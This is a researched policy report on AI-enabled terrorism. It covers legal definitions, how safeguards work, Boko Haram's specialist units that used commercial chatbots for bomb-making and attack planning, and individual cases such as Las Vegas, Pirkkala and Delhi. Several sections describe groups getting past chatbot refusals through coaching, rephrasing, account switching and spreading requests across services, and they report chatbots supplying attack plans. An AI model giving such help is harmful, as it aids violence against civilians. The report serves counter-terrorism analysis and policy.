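# Policy levers for reducing AI-enabled terrorism

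## What AI-enabled terrorism is and where policy can act

AI-enabled terrorism is the use of AI systems to prepare, carry out, promote or fund ideologically motivated violence against civilians or the state. The systems are mostly commercial chatbots and image, audio or video generators, which terrorists use much as other people do, for research, translation, drafting and troubleshooting. In early 2024, *The Next Paradigm-Shattering Threat?* (Wells, 2024) found only limited experiments, most of them with propaganda. That description is out of date. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, an October 2026 analysis from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025.

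A policy lever is a decision by a government, a developer or an intermediary that changes how easily terrorists get useful help from AI. Much of the difficulty is in matching levers to cases, because a measure that works on a chatbot company may have no effect on a model running on someone's own computer.

### Which violence counts

Jonathan Hall, the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, divides the British legal definition of terrorism into three conditions in *Independent Review on Classification of Extreme Violence Used in Southport Attack* (2025). The act must be grave enough, for example because it involves serious violence or creates a serious risk to public safety. It must be designed to influence a government or international organisation, or to intimidate the public or a section of it. The person must also act to advance "a political, religious, racial or ideological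 cause". European Union law, as quoted in Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026), covers a list of crimes when they are committed to seriously intimidate a population, coerce a government or international organisation, or destabilise a country's basic structures. The quoted text doesn't mention a cause, so on its face an attack meant only to terrify could count as terrorism under EU law but not under British law.

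Whether many recorded cases count as terrorism depends on that condition about a cause. The judge who sentenced Axel Rudakubana to 52 years for the Southport murders of July 2024 accepted that there was no evidence of a cause, but called his culpability equivalent to that of a terrorist murderer. Prosecutors told Hall that they struggle most when a suspect's devices contain contradictory ideological material, or none at all. Hall wants people to stop calling such suspects "mixed, unstable or unclear", a former official category still used in public debate, because it confuses what a person believes with what a court can prove. Someone who moves from neo-Nazism to jihadism within months may still be pursuing a cause when they attack.

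School attacks are borderline cases under the legal definition of terrorism more often than most attacks. The 1999 Columbine massacre comes up repeatedly in British terrorism investigations, and in the year to March 2024 concerns about school massacres accounted for 162 of the 6,921 referrals to Prevent, the UK's counter-radicalisation programme. Yet Hall expects few young copycats to meet the definition, because they are driven more by grudges than by a cause.

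In 2025 the FBI began using a new category, "nihilistic violent extremism", for crimes committed in pursuit of goals that stem from hatred of society and a wish to see it collapse. Clifford (2026), in *‘Nihilistic Violent Extremism’ Isn’t a Thing*, objects that the label lumps together neo-Nazis, sexual extortionists and mass shooters because they share online spaces. News outlets applied it to the May 2026 shooting at the Islamic Center of San Diego, although the attackers' purported manifesto described them as neo-Nazi accelerationists (people who want to hasten social collapse) and mentioned nihilism only once, as something to fight. Ware (2025), in *A Terrorism of Vengeance*, argues instead for broadening the idea of terrorism to include many school shootings.

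The narrower reading seems safer for counting cases. Hall objects to a wider definition on practical grounds, because it would expose people who are plainly not terrorists, such as those who swap violent war footage, to detention for up to 14 days before charge, border examinations without suspicion and prosecution for encouraging terrorism. He proposed a separate offence for planning a mass-casualty attack without a terrorist purpose. According to the parliamentary record on Parallel Parliament (2025), ministers agreed to keep the definition and accepted that the law must change to deal with extreme violence where nobody can prove an ideology.

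A chatbot developer has much less reason to care whether an attacker is a terrorist. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, cites two attackers who used chatbots: the man behind the Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion in January 2025, and a Finnish 16-year-old who spent months refining a manifesto and a plan before stabbing three classmates in May 2025. Whether either was a terrorist is debatable. Safeguards should block the kind of help they sought whatever the motive, so such cases are evidence about safeguards even when they don't count as terrorist plots.

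### Three kinds of user

An organised group with trainers and money can assign people to learn a tool and then teach others. Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement, did this with chatbots through what ADF Magazine describes as specialised units and internal training. Such groups are usually cautious about technology. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains that a failed experiment can expose a network or kill its members, and that guns and several types of bomb, which account for over 80 percent of attacks in the last decade, already work. Groups therefore adopt technology that is commercially available and proven. In 2023 that was a reason to expect slow adoption of AI, but it is a weak reason now that chatbots are cheap, familiar and easy to use.

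A chatbot may stand in for the trainer or knowledgeable acquaintance that a small cell or lone attacker lacks. According to Europol, EU states reported 45 completed, failed or foiled attacks in 2025. Lone actors carried out 12 of the 22 completed attacks and used a blade in nine of those 12. Because using a knife takes no technical advice, any help from a model in such cases is more likely to be with choosing a target, planning the day or strengthening the attacker's resolve.

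A sympathiser who makes propaganda may never intend to attack anyone, but propaganda was the most common ground for jihadist terrorism arrests in the EU in 2025. It accounted for 91 of 347 arrests, compared with 53 for preparing an attack. Europol adds that much AI-generated extremist material is hateful but lawful, which limits what police can do about it. People also move between roles. In October 2025, Italian police arrested a 16-year-old who ran a messaging channel that urged violence against Jews and foreigners. They had already found knives and axes in a search.

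### Models, safeguards and who runs them

A large language model is a program that answers a piece of text by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training the model on large amounts of writing. That writing includes chemistry, engineering and military history, which can help attackers as well as students. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time.

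A safeguard is any measure that stops a model or service from helping with harm. In refusal training, the developer trains the model further on examples of harmful requests and proper refusals. This makes refusal likely but not guaranteed, and more reliable for some requests than for others. Content filters are separate programs that check the user's message or the model's answer and block what they recognise as dangerous. Account bans cut off the customer rather than blocking individual messages. Hedged compliance is a safeguard failure in which a response warns the user or appears to refuse, then supplies the harmful content. Someone counting refusals carelessly would score it as a success.

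How much of this protection remains depends on who runs the model. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer can see how it is used, change it or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, which anyone with enough computing power can download, run and alter, and which nobody can recall. A hosted model is any model, closed or open-weight, that a company runs on its own machines for users. An inference provider does this for paying customers, often with other developers' open-weight models. The same open-weight model may therefore run with filters and logs at one provider and with neither on a private computer. The private copy may also be a stripped model, meaning one altered after release to remove its tendency to refuse, for example by abliteration.

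Open-weight models spread mainly through repositories, websites where developers publish them for download. CSIS notes that one repository, Hugging Face, offered 368,944 text-generation models on 26 May 2026. This count is a poor measure of danger because it includes weak models and minor variants as well as strong models, but it shows how many models a policy limited to a few famous chatbots would miss.

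### The chain from intent to attack

AI can contribute to an attack only if someone wants to carry one out. Police, schools, prevention programmes and platforms that remove propaganda all try to reduce that intent. AI can affect intent as well as the later stages of an attack. CSIS warns that a chatbot built or used as a companion could validate grievances and keep an isolated person engaged for months, though it notes that most isolated people never become terrorists.

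The person then needs access to a model, through an account or a download. Developers and inference providers decide which customers to accept and what proof of identity to require. Repositories decide which models to host. Legislators can impose duties on all of them.

The next factor is the model's capability to give correct and relevant help. The relevant measure for policy is uplift, the help a model gives beyond what the same person could have obtained in similar time from ordinary public sources. A fluent but wrong answer provides no uplift. Developers influence capability when they choose training data and decide what to release, and governments can test models or require tests. Most developers' safety tests concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, whereas most attackers use knives, guns, fire and simple bombs.

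A capable model may still refuse harmful requests. Its "willingness" to help means how often it answers them, and refusal training and filters can lower that rate. The developer does the training, and an inference provider can choose whether to add its own filters.

Even when a model answers, the service's staff or software may spot a pattern across several conversations. The service can then close the account and alert the police, who need a way to receive and assess the report. This kind of detection can work for ordinary web use. Europol reports that internet searches about making explosives led to the detection of two young men in Belgium in September 2025. But Hall warns that many young people share violent material and boast of violent plans, only a tiny fraction act, and no algorithm can reliably tell which of them will.

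An attacker must still do the physical work of obtaining materials, getting them to work and reaching the target, and must keep his nerve. CSIS observes that many attacks fail because of stress, inexperience or bad logistics, and that biological weapons require laboratories and hands-on skill that text does not convey. It therefore expects AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent, rather than produce a wave of sophisticated plots. Legislators act at this stage by controlling weapons and explosive ingredients, and police by surveillance and arrest. Hall considers gun control, rather than terrorism law, Britain's main protection against school shooters, so he thinks reliable 3D-printed guns would change a great deal.

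Breaking the chain removes the model's contribution but does not necessarily prevent the attack, since a person with a kitchen knife can go from intent to attack without a model. Control over the four middle links depends on where the model runs.

| Link | Closed model | Open-weight model at an inference provider | Open-weight model on a private computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Developer accepts or bans customers | Provider accepts or bans customers | Repository can delist the model, but existing copies remain |
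| Capability | Developer, before and after release | Developer before release; provider chooses which models to offer | Developer, before release only |
| Willingness | Developer, before and after release | Developer before release; provider can add filters | Developer before release; user can undo the training |
| Notice | Developer | Provider | No company; police only if they examine the device |

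Once an open-weight model is on a private computer, the levers that still work are mostly the old counter-terrorism ones of finding would-be attackers and controlling the materials they need.

### Kinds of evidence

Interviews with former members can reveal how a group organised its use of AI, who taught whom, and what members believed they gained, but such interviews are rare and hard to arrange. Antonia Juelich, who interviewed former Boko Haram members, explains in *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that she had worked on the case for almost a decade and still needed a long time to build trust. Former fighters may exaggerate or conceal things, and they cannot know how well they would have done without the chatbot. Their accounts also become outdated. Juelich's interviewees were last involved in 2024, according to ADF Magazine, so they describe models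 that developers have since replaced several times.

Case files (charge sheets, chat logs, material from seized phones) link a particular person to a particular request. They cover only the plots that came to light, and the details behind an allegation may stay undisclosed for a long time. Canadian police alleged in August 2026 that a Montreal teenager had used AI in possible planning for a school attack, but ICCT found that the details were still not public two months later. A chat log also doesn't establish what the model added. Indian investigators reportedly say that the main suspect in the November 2025 Delhi bombing learned about explosives from both YouTube and ChatGPT, but that account doesn't separate the effects of the two. A rise in the number of cases is ambiguous too, because some increase would occur simply because more people use chatbots for everything.

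In prompt tests, researchers pose as users, send harmful requests and grade the replies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, ran such tests covertly for its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) identified the services as Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. Prompt tests are the best available method for comparing how readily different models help, and anyone can repeat them after a model is updated. They do not establish that terrorists ask in the same way. They also do not measure uplift unless the graders check the replies for accuracy and compare them with the results of a web search. Even if an investigator judges a plan viable, the test does not show that it could overcome the physical obstacles to an attack.

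Controlled trials measure uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign people to work with a model or with ordinary internet access alone, give both groups the same task and compare the results. Random assignment lets them attribute an average difference to the model, which none of the other methods can do. However, trials are less realistic because the participants are volunteers without violent intent and the tasks have to be safe substitutes for the real ones. Trials are also slow, and a finding that last year's model gave novices little help may not hold for this year's.

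## How Boko Haram's factions used commercial chatbots

The most detailed evidence on how an organised terrorist group uses chatbots comes from northeastern Nigeria. In July 2026 the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy published Antonia Juelich's field study "God has helped us, and so will AI", which takes its title from a former commander's remark. Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she concluded that the group had adopted AI faster, more extensively and more systematically than earlier analysis suggested.

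Conflict involving Boko Haram has killed about 43,000 people and displaced about 3.1 million in the Lake Chad Basin since the early 2000s, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. The movement's two rival factions are Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is affiliated with Islamic State, and Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS). Juelich interviewed people from both.

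Only a year earlier, GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, had described African terrorist groups' use of AI as emerging, "with little sophistication". Its evidence on ISWAP concerned the editing of videos and written messages. Both descriptions may be accurate but incomplete. Researchers who follow a group online can see the videos it publishes but not the questions it asks a chatbot about a faulty weapon.

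### Training and specialist units

Former ISWAP members described repeated sessions between 2023 and 2025 in which foreign operatives, whom they linked to Islamic State, taught selected commanders how to phrase requests to chatbots and get past refusals. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and chosen fighters from across the faction's territory. In *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, Chow (2026) reports that a former commander remembered first seeing OpenAI's logo at a session in 2023 or 2024, where dozens of members sat in front of a big screen.

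Besides teaching, the trainers supplied laptops with privacy and encryption tools, helped set up accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms, and gave follow-up help. Former JAS members said their faction had also received training, but through different jihadist contacts.

Both factions then set up dedicated AI units staffed with engineers, weapons specialists and bomb-makers. ASIS International puts each unit at five to 20 people. A former JAS commander remembered one with 23 people working in a solar-powered room, according to an Al Jazeera article that appears in Dominican Republic Post's *‘Just ask Grok’* (2026).

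HSToday reports that lower-ranking fighters generally could not use the tools, so they passed questions up to a commander or a member of the unit. That person queried a chatbot, turned the output into advice and sent it back down. The unit also managed the accounts and subscriptions, with help from Islamic State contacts outside Nigeria. When a chatbot refused, trained users tried to work around the refusal or asked the outside trainers for help. When a company blocked an account, or the account became risky to use, they moved to another.

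Because of this arrangement, any benefit the units got from a chatbot is weak evidence of how much it would help a lone attacker without technical knowledge. A bomb-maker can recognise a wrong answer that would mislead or kill a beginner, and can ask a better question next time. The arrangement also makes chatbot use harder to disrupt, because the group doesn't lose the practice when one trained member dies or defects.

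Interviewees named six products: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok, Meta AI and the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot. The New York Times' *How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle* reports that Juelich found members used the products interchangeably. The terrorism scholar Daniel Byman told the newspaper that terrorist groups mix systems to avoid each company's restrictions. The testimony therefore gives no basis for ranking the six developers, although several headlines named Grok.

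All six are hosted services, so each developer could in principle have seen its own part of the traffic and closed the accounts. But when a group spreads its questions over six services, each company sees only a fragment, and a refusal from one company does little to stop the group if another company's product answers.

### Use before, during and after operations

Before an attack, members used chatbots to identify captured military hardware, fix weapons, refine explosive devices and plan the operation. Skai.gr's *ISIS και Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek account of Al Jazeera's reporting, reports that roughly ten of the 27 interviewees spoke about AI and explosives. Bomb-makers often kept a laptop beside them and consulted the chatbot whenever they ran into a problem. Some interviewees also mentioned work on armed drones. During operations, members asked for tactical adjustments, and afterwards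 they asked what had gone wrong.

One former fighter told Juelich that the group had once sent 200 men on an attack and lost 60. He said the group learned, with AI's help, that sending 20 sometimes made more sense. This may be true, but a commander who had lost almost a third of his force might have reached the same conclusion without AI.

Much of the information the bomb-makers sought was already available in manuals or online. Juelich thinks the new part is how they obtained it. She told the news agency AFP that chatbots gave members step-by-step instructions and let them ask specific questions (*From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, carried by eNCA). Unlike a manual, a chatbot can respond to the user's particular problem and then to the next one. Members of an isolated unit would otherwise need an experienced colleague for that, and such colleagues are scarce in an insurgency.

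Some interviewees said the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons. Its use of AI remained conventional, but Juelich treats this past interest as a warning about what such groups might try with chemical or biological weapons. She told the Washington Examiner (*How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, 2026) that governments and companies should focus on an "operational middle ground" of everyday military problems, which debates about catastrophic weapons tend to overlook.

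### The motorcycle attack

In the best-documented episode, ISWAP fighters on motorcycles attacked a military base in Nigeria, but a defensive trench stopped them. Before trying again, they consulted AI about jumping the trench. They wanted to copy a technique from a film, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. Mechanics modified the motorcycles using tips from chatbots. Political Wire's *Terrorist groups are using AI to gain an edge in battle* (2026) quotes a New York Times account that the riders then practised over holes they had dug and filled with broken glass and fire. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump, and the second attack succeeded.

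The chatbots seem to have helped with the machines, but the riders learned to cross a trench on them only through practice, which killed 18 of them. If those figures cover everyone who trained, more than two thirds died. Another former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," but this group went through lethal trial and error even with the chatbots' advice.

The episode also does not show that the group needed a chatbot. It had mechanics, motorcycles and a film to imitate, and motorcycle enthusiasts have long shared this kind of advice. It differed from a small cell in its willingness to lose 18 people in rehearsals.

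Safeguards would also struggle with this example. As The New York Times points out, learning to jump a motorcycle is not inherently harmful, and a chatbot that refused to discuss it would mostly frustrate hobbyists. Refusal training works on the content of a request, which was innocent here. To have any chance of blocking the request, a company would have had to notice who was asking or what else the account had asked about.

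### When the interviews took place and which models they concern

Press accounts give different dates for the interviews. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) places them in 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025. Juelich herself dates them to summer 2025 and early 2026 in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), an article for the legal and security publication Lawfare. Small Wars Journal appears to have confused the interview dates with the period the interviewees described.

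That period is mainly 2023 and 2024, according to Enikos' *«Ρώτα το Grok»* (2026), and The New York Times reports that the methods generally run to the end of 2024. Chow reports that the group was using the tools as recently as mid-2025, and the accounts of training also extend into that year. But ADF Magazine says the interviewees were last involved in 2024, so either some of them left later or they learned about 2025 from people who had stayed. The testimony about 2025 is therefore weaker than the rest.

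Most of the study thus concerns chatbots from when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and their variants. Developers have since changed both the models and the safeguards. Better refusal training and filters could block requests that succeeded in 2024, but a more capable model could give better help whenever those measures fail. Juelich did not test the group's methods against current safeguards, so her study does not show which change matters more.

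Other evidence suggests that newer models have the same problem. Juelich's Lawfare article cites, alongside her interviews, the GAO's November 2026 finding that all four chatbots in its covert tests produced viable attack plans. The GAO's investigators were not a trained jihadist unit, but if government auditors could get past newer safeguards, it is difficult to argue that those safeguards would have stopped Boko Haram's specialists.

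### How much weight the testimony can bear

The interviewees were recalling events from up to three years earlier, and some may have exaggerated the group's sophistication or attributed their own decisions to a chatbot to avoid responsibility. One former ISWAP commander claimed, "There is nothing we haven't received an answer on." Others said that chatbots sometimes refused requests about weapons, explosives and attack planning, but called the refusals manageable. The commander may have meant that the group always got an answer eventually, but his claim alone gives a misleading picture of the safeguards.

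The study relies on interviews rather than chat logs, so nobody can check what members typed, which version of a product they used or whether its answers were correct. Enikos cautions that the accounts do not show that every answer was accurate or that every attempt to use an answer worked.

The claims about organisation seem the most reliable. People from two rival factions, with different trainers, described similar instruction and units. They gave mundane details about laptops, subscriptions and who could ask questions that they had little reason to invent. But the sample cannot show how common AI use was across the movement. ADF Magazine reports that the sample included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, who were more likely than ordinary fighters to have seen the tools.

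Claims about the chatbots' effects are much weaker. Interviewees reported more powerful bombs and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. But Islamic State's network has also long passed on weapons skills, drone knowledge and battlefield tactics, and the factions had just put their engineers and bomb-makers to work together. Any of these could have improved the results. Isolating the chatbots' effect would require comparison with a similar unit that had the same advisers and specialists but no chatbot, and the evidence includes no such unit.

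Juelich's study does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, and it does not claim that AI made possible any attack the group could not otherwise have carried out. ASIS International attributes a stronger claim to it, that parallel improvements "enabled complex operations" such as coordinated drone attacks at several sites. Interviews alone could not establish that AI caused such operations. The study is good evidence that the group adopted AI but only suggestive evidence that AI made it more capable, which is consistent with CSIS's view that AI "will not transform terrorism overnight".

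### Organised misuse beyond Nigeria

Juelich thinks other Islamic State affiliates have probably received similar training, because the organisation spreads technical skills across its provinces. This is an inference, since she interviewed only former Boko Haram members.

Tech Against Terrorism, a counter-terrorism organisation, infiltrated a technical forum where Islamic State supporters exchanged instructions on using AI and getting past its restrictions, according to the Dominican Republic Post. In April 2025 the Qimam Electronic Foundation, a media outlet that supports Islamic State, circulated a guide to AI tools and their security and privacy risks, GNET reports.

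Researchers at Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, told DW that both Islamic State and right-wing groups regularly discuss AI in messaging channels. The researchers saw extremists share prompts, work together to get the answers they wanted and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

Like Boko Haram's units, these online communities pool what individuals learn, though they have no solar-powered room or chain of command. A method one person discovers becomes available to people who could not have found it themselves. A developer that judges its safeguards by how often they stop a user working alone will overestimate how well they work against such a group.

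### The developers' replies

Juelich briefed Anthropic and Google before publication. Google's spokesman, Karl Ryan, disputed the research, telling The New York Times that the company's technical experts had reviewed it and found the responses "neither specific nor detailed enough to result in misuse". It is unclear which responses he meant. The same article also covers a set of prompt tests, and his reply would fit those better than Juelich's study, which is based on interviews. If he meant the study, Google would need to explain how its experts judged the responses, since the study does not reproduce chat logs.

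OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that it prohibits terrorist activity and designs its systems to refuse requests about building weapons or facilitating violence. It said it can disable accounts, block related ones and work with law enforcement. Anthropic pointed to its automated safeguards, threat intelligence teams and outside partnerships, and added, "No single company can counter these threats alone." In the newspaper's account, neither company disputed the testimony or said whether it had found the accounts that Boko Haram used.

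Developers also told The New York Times that their newer models have stronger safety measures and that some of the information in question has legitimate uses. The second point is a fair reply to the motorcycle example and to questions about logistics, but not to requests about explosives design and attack planning, which safeguards are supposed to block.

OpenAI was right to mention related accounts. Interviewees described moving on after a block, which implies that companies sometimes acted, but that closing one account at a time only slowed the group down. The Islamic State contacts who helped with subscriptions were outside Nigeria, so a company looking for customers in a conflict zone could have missed them.

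### What Juelich asks of companies and governments

Juelich mainly asks developers to build and test safeguards against organised groups, whose members share methods, receive coaching, try again after a refusal and switch accounts. A test that checks whether the model refuses a single harmful request from a new account would miss most of that behaviour. She also wants governments, companies and researchers to share evidence sooner.

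Chow does not think one careful company can solve the problem. "We are only as strong as the weakest one," she told the Washington Examiner. Her findings support this, because the group used six products and was not attached to any of them. Stronger safeguards at Anthropic or OpenAI would still slow the group down, and might deprive it of the best model for a task, but many requests would move to other services unless those improved too. One of the six developers is Chinese, so a purely American standard would not cover all of them. Chow notes growing calls for the United States and China to discuss terrorist misuse in their AI safety talks.

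Juelich recommends that governments treat terrorist adoption of AI as a present security problem and find out how widely it has spread, which groups the trainers have reached and what stronger models would let those groups do. Intelligence agencies are better placed than developers to answer the first two questions. The people who taught ISWAP travelled to its camps, supplied equipment and helped arrange subscriptions, and an agency can look for all of that without access to chat logs. Disrupting the trainers would also work whichever chatbot they were teaching, though commanders would keep the skills they had already learned.

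Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, has proposed an AI threat fusion centre where government officials with security clearance and company representatives would share intelligence, account data and outside research under controlled conditions, and run classified tests of models. In this case, Juelich's interviews could supply dates and working practices, intelligence agencies could identify the trainers, and developers could search for the accounts. The proposal fits the evidence well, but a centre that handles classified American intelligence is unlikely to admit DeepSeek.

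## Plots and attacks by individuals and small cells that involved a chatbot

Boko Haram's units had engineers who could check a chatbot's answers and outside trainers they could call when it refused. A teenager planning alone usually has neither, so the Nigerian interviews are a poor guide to how much a chatbot would help him. The evidence on individuals and small cells comes mainly from case files, and most public accounts of these cases describe what the person typed but not what the chatbot replied.

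### Two counts of the cases

ICCT's October 2026 analysis, by Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova, covers plots in Europe and North America in which generative AI had an operational role. It excludes the many militants and sympathisers who use AI only to make or spread propaganda. It also excludes the Delhi bombing and a stabbing attempt in Israel, both of which reportedly involved ChatGPT, because they occurred outside those regions.

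The introduction to the analysis gives two totals, "at least eleven" plots and, shortly afterward, twelve violent plots that chatbots supported. These are consistent, since "at least eleven" is a minimum, but the introduction doesn't explain the difference. The twelfth plot may fall just outside the first description, perhaps because of its date or location, or the researchers may have added a case late without updating the earlier sentence. The difference is unimportant, and "about a dozen" is a fair summary.

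Known chatbot cases still seem to be a small minority of known plots. The dozen plots over 22 months equal little more than a quarter of the 45 cases that Europol recorded in the EU in 2025 alone, and they come from a larger area. This is only a rough comparison, because the two organisations count different things.

Tech Against Terrorism has tracked more than 30 public cases in which AI acted as an "operational assistant", according to its press release *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (1 July 2026). The cases involve at least 11 AI tools, and the organisation links them to more than 70 deaths. Its tracker is larger than ICCT's dataset at least partly because it covers mass violence as well as terrorism and violent extremism, so it can include a school attacker with no political cause. Many cases probably appear in both, so adding the two totals would count those cases twice.

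In mid-November 2026, Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých*, a Czech report on a public hearing in Britain, gave the same totals as in July: more than 30 cases and more than 70 deaths. Because these figures are rounded, the tracker could have added several cases since July without changing them. The Czech outlet may also have repeated the July numbers.

### Why "linked to" does not mean "caused by"

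The Czech headline translates roughly as "AI helped plan attacks. More than 70 dead confirmed." The article's summary is worded more carefully and attributes the link between AI and those deaths to Tech Against Terrorism. The count covers deaths in attacks where somebody used AI, but the headline presents them as deaths that AI helped cause.

Showing that a chatbot caused a death requires showing that the victim would have lived if the attacker had not used it. The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, apply a version of this "but-for" test when deciding what to include. They wrote that ChatGPT's role in the Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion "appears to be secondary", but included the case anyway because it was one of the first prominent attacks with a reported link to generative AI.

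Tech Against Terrorism's description of its cases sets a lower standard, since an assistant can help with something that would have happened anyway. The death toll also doesn't reflect how much the assistant contributed. If an attacker asks a chatbot to tidy up a manifesto and then kills ten people, all ten deaths are counted as linked to AI. A few very deadly attacks can therefore make up most of the total, even if the chatbot's role in them was trivial.

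Which attacks count as AI-enabled also depends on what "AI" means. The man who drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans on 1 January 2025, killing 14 people, had used smart glasses for reconnaissance, according to an essay by Broekaert and Clarke for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. He is not known to have consulted a chatbot, and better chatbot safeguards would not have stopped him from filming a street with his glasses. Yet the attack keeps coming up in discussions of AI and terrorism. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) quotes Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House, referring to terrorism in his home state of Louisiana as he praised a bill on generative AI.

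### The Las Vegas explosion

Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US Special Forces soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025, just before the vehicle exploded. Seven people had minor injuries. According to the AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT Reportedly Referenced During Las Vegas Cybertruck Explosion Planning*, he reportedly used ChatGPT to look for publicly available information on explosives, ammunition and the rules on fireworks. He made these queries in the morning and early afternoon of 27 December 2024, five days before the explosion, according to logs released by Las Vegas police.

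OpenAI said at the time that ChatGPT had replied with information already public on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activity. This is the company's own account, but it is consistent with the questions, since anyone can look up fireworks rules and a shop that sells ammunition will answer questions about it.

Livelsberger could almost certainly have managed without the chatbot. He had long military experience, and a search engine would have given him most of what he asked for. The chatbot may have saved him some time, which would count as uplift. But he made the queries within a single day, several days before the explosion, so a few extra hours of searching would probably not have stopped him.

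The Livelsberger case is a weak argument for stricter refusals, because a model that declined to explain fireworks rules would inconvenience many legitimate users before it hindered a similar attacker.

### Two teenagers with knives

In May 2025 a 16-year-old stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, found court records showing that he had used ChatGPT to research a stabbing attack. The Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports that he also allegedly used a chatbot to produce his manifesto and attack plan. Neither account gives much detail about how ChatGPT responded or whether it discouraged him.

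The Pirkkala attacker didn't need a chatbot to find a knife or a school, so it probably gave him very little uplift. But he worked on the manifesto and the plan for months, and a search engine would not have drafted text with him or discussed it with him. A chatbot that helps someone develop a violent idea for that long could strengthen their commitment without giving them any dangerous information. It is unknown whether this happened in Pirkkala. The chatbot's replies would be the best evidence, because they would show whether it encouraged him, stayed neutral or objected.

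Months of work on the Pirkkala stabbing plan would also give a developer far more evidence to notice than the Las Vegas case did, provided that its systems analyzed activity across conversations and the boy kept using the same account. Livelsberger's logged queries cover part of one day and look fairly ordinary.

In Israel, a teenager consulted ChatGPT before attempting a stabbing on 5 March 2025. Steven Stalinsky of the Middle East Media Research Institute included the case in the study that The Algemeiner covered. It resembles the later Pirkkala case but is described in less detail. This attacker also chose a knife, so the chatbot is unlikely to have made the attempt possible. The consultation alone doesn't show whether he wanted advice, reassurance or something to write down.

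ICCT aimed to compare real plots with experts' predictions. The research it reviews covers biological weapons, cyber-attacks, drones and autonomous vehicles, all of which are very different from what the two teenagers did.

### The Red Fort bombing

The strongest allegation of technical help comes from India, where a car bomb killed and injured people near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025. India's National Investigation Agency alleges that the accused, whom it links to al-Qaeda, used ChatGPT to get instructions for making rockets and explosive mixtures, according to *AI Misused for Terror Engineering in Delhi Red Fort Blast* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. According to the entry, they also used AI platforms to research weaponised drones.

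The allegations described in the entry's AI-written summary do not establish its claim that the misuse "directly contributed" to the blast. The attackers used a car, so whatever they learned about rockets and drones did not contribute to this attack. Information about explosive mixtures could have, but investigators would need to show that the mixture in the car matched one that ChatGPT had described and rule out other sources, including YouTube.

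Repetition has made the claim look better supported than it is. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) presents the group's use of ChatGPT as a finding by Tech Against Terrorism. But that organisation's tracker consists of public cases, so its information very likely comes from the same Indian investigators. The OECD entry, the tracker and the newspaper article probably all rely on one source.

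Of the cases here, Delhi is the hardest in which to rule out real uplift from a chatbot, though only the full logs could confirm it. The group reportedly built and tested devices, the kind of work for which Boko Haram's bomb-makers kept a chatbot at hand. But the group may have needed little help from ChatGPT, since several of the people Indian police arrested were doctors, who are used to reading technical material. Around the time of the blast, police also seized nearly three tonnes of suspected explosives and ingredients from the wider network. Gathering that much takes money, storage space and people who can keep a secret, none of which a chatbot supplies.

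The size of the seizure also matters for choosing policy levers, because police and sellers are more likely to notice tonnes of material than a chatbot company is to notice a few chemistry questions from someone who may well sound like a student.

### Products named in the cases

| Case | Product named | Method of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | ChatGPT | Vehicle explosion |
| Israel, March 2025 | ChatGPT | Knife (attempt) |
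| Pirkkala, May 2025 | ChatGPT | Knife |
| Palm Springs, May 2025 | An AI chat application that prosecutors did not name | Bomb |
| Delhi, November 2025 | ChatGPT, among other AI platforms | Car bomb |
| Montreal, August 2026 | None | Arrest before any attack |

A man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. US prosecutors said he had researched explosives with an unnamed chatbot application. The Tumbler Ridge and Florida State University shootings involved ChatGPT.

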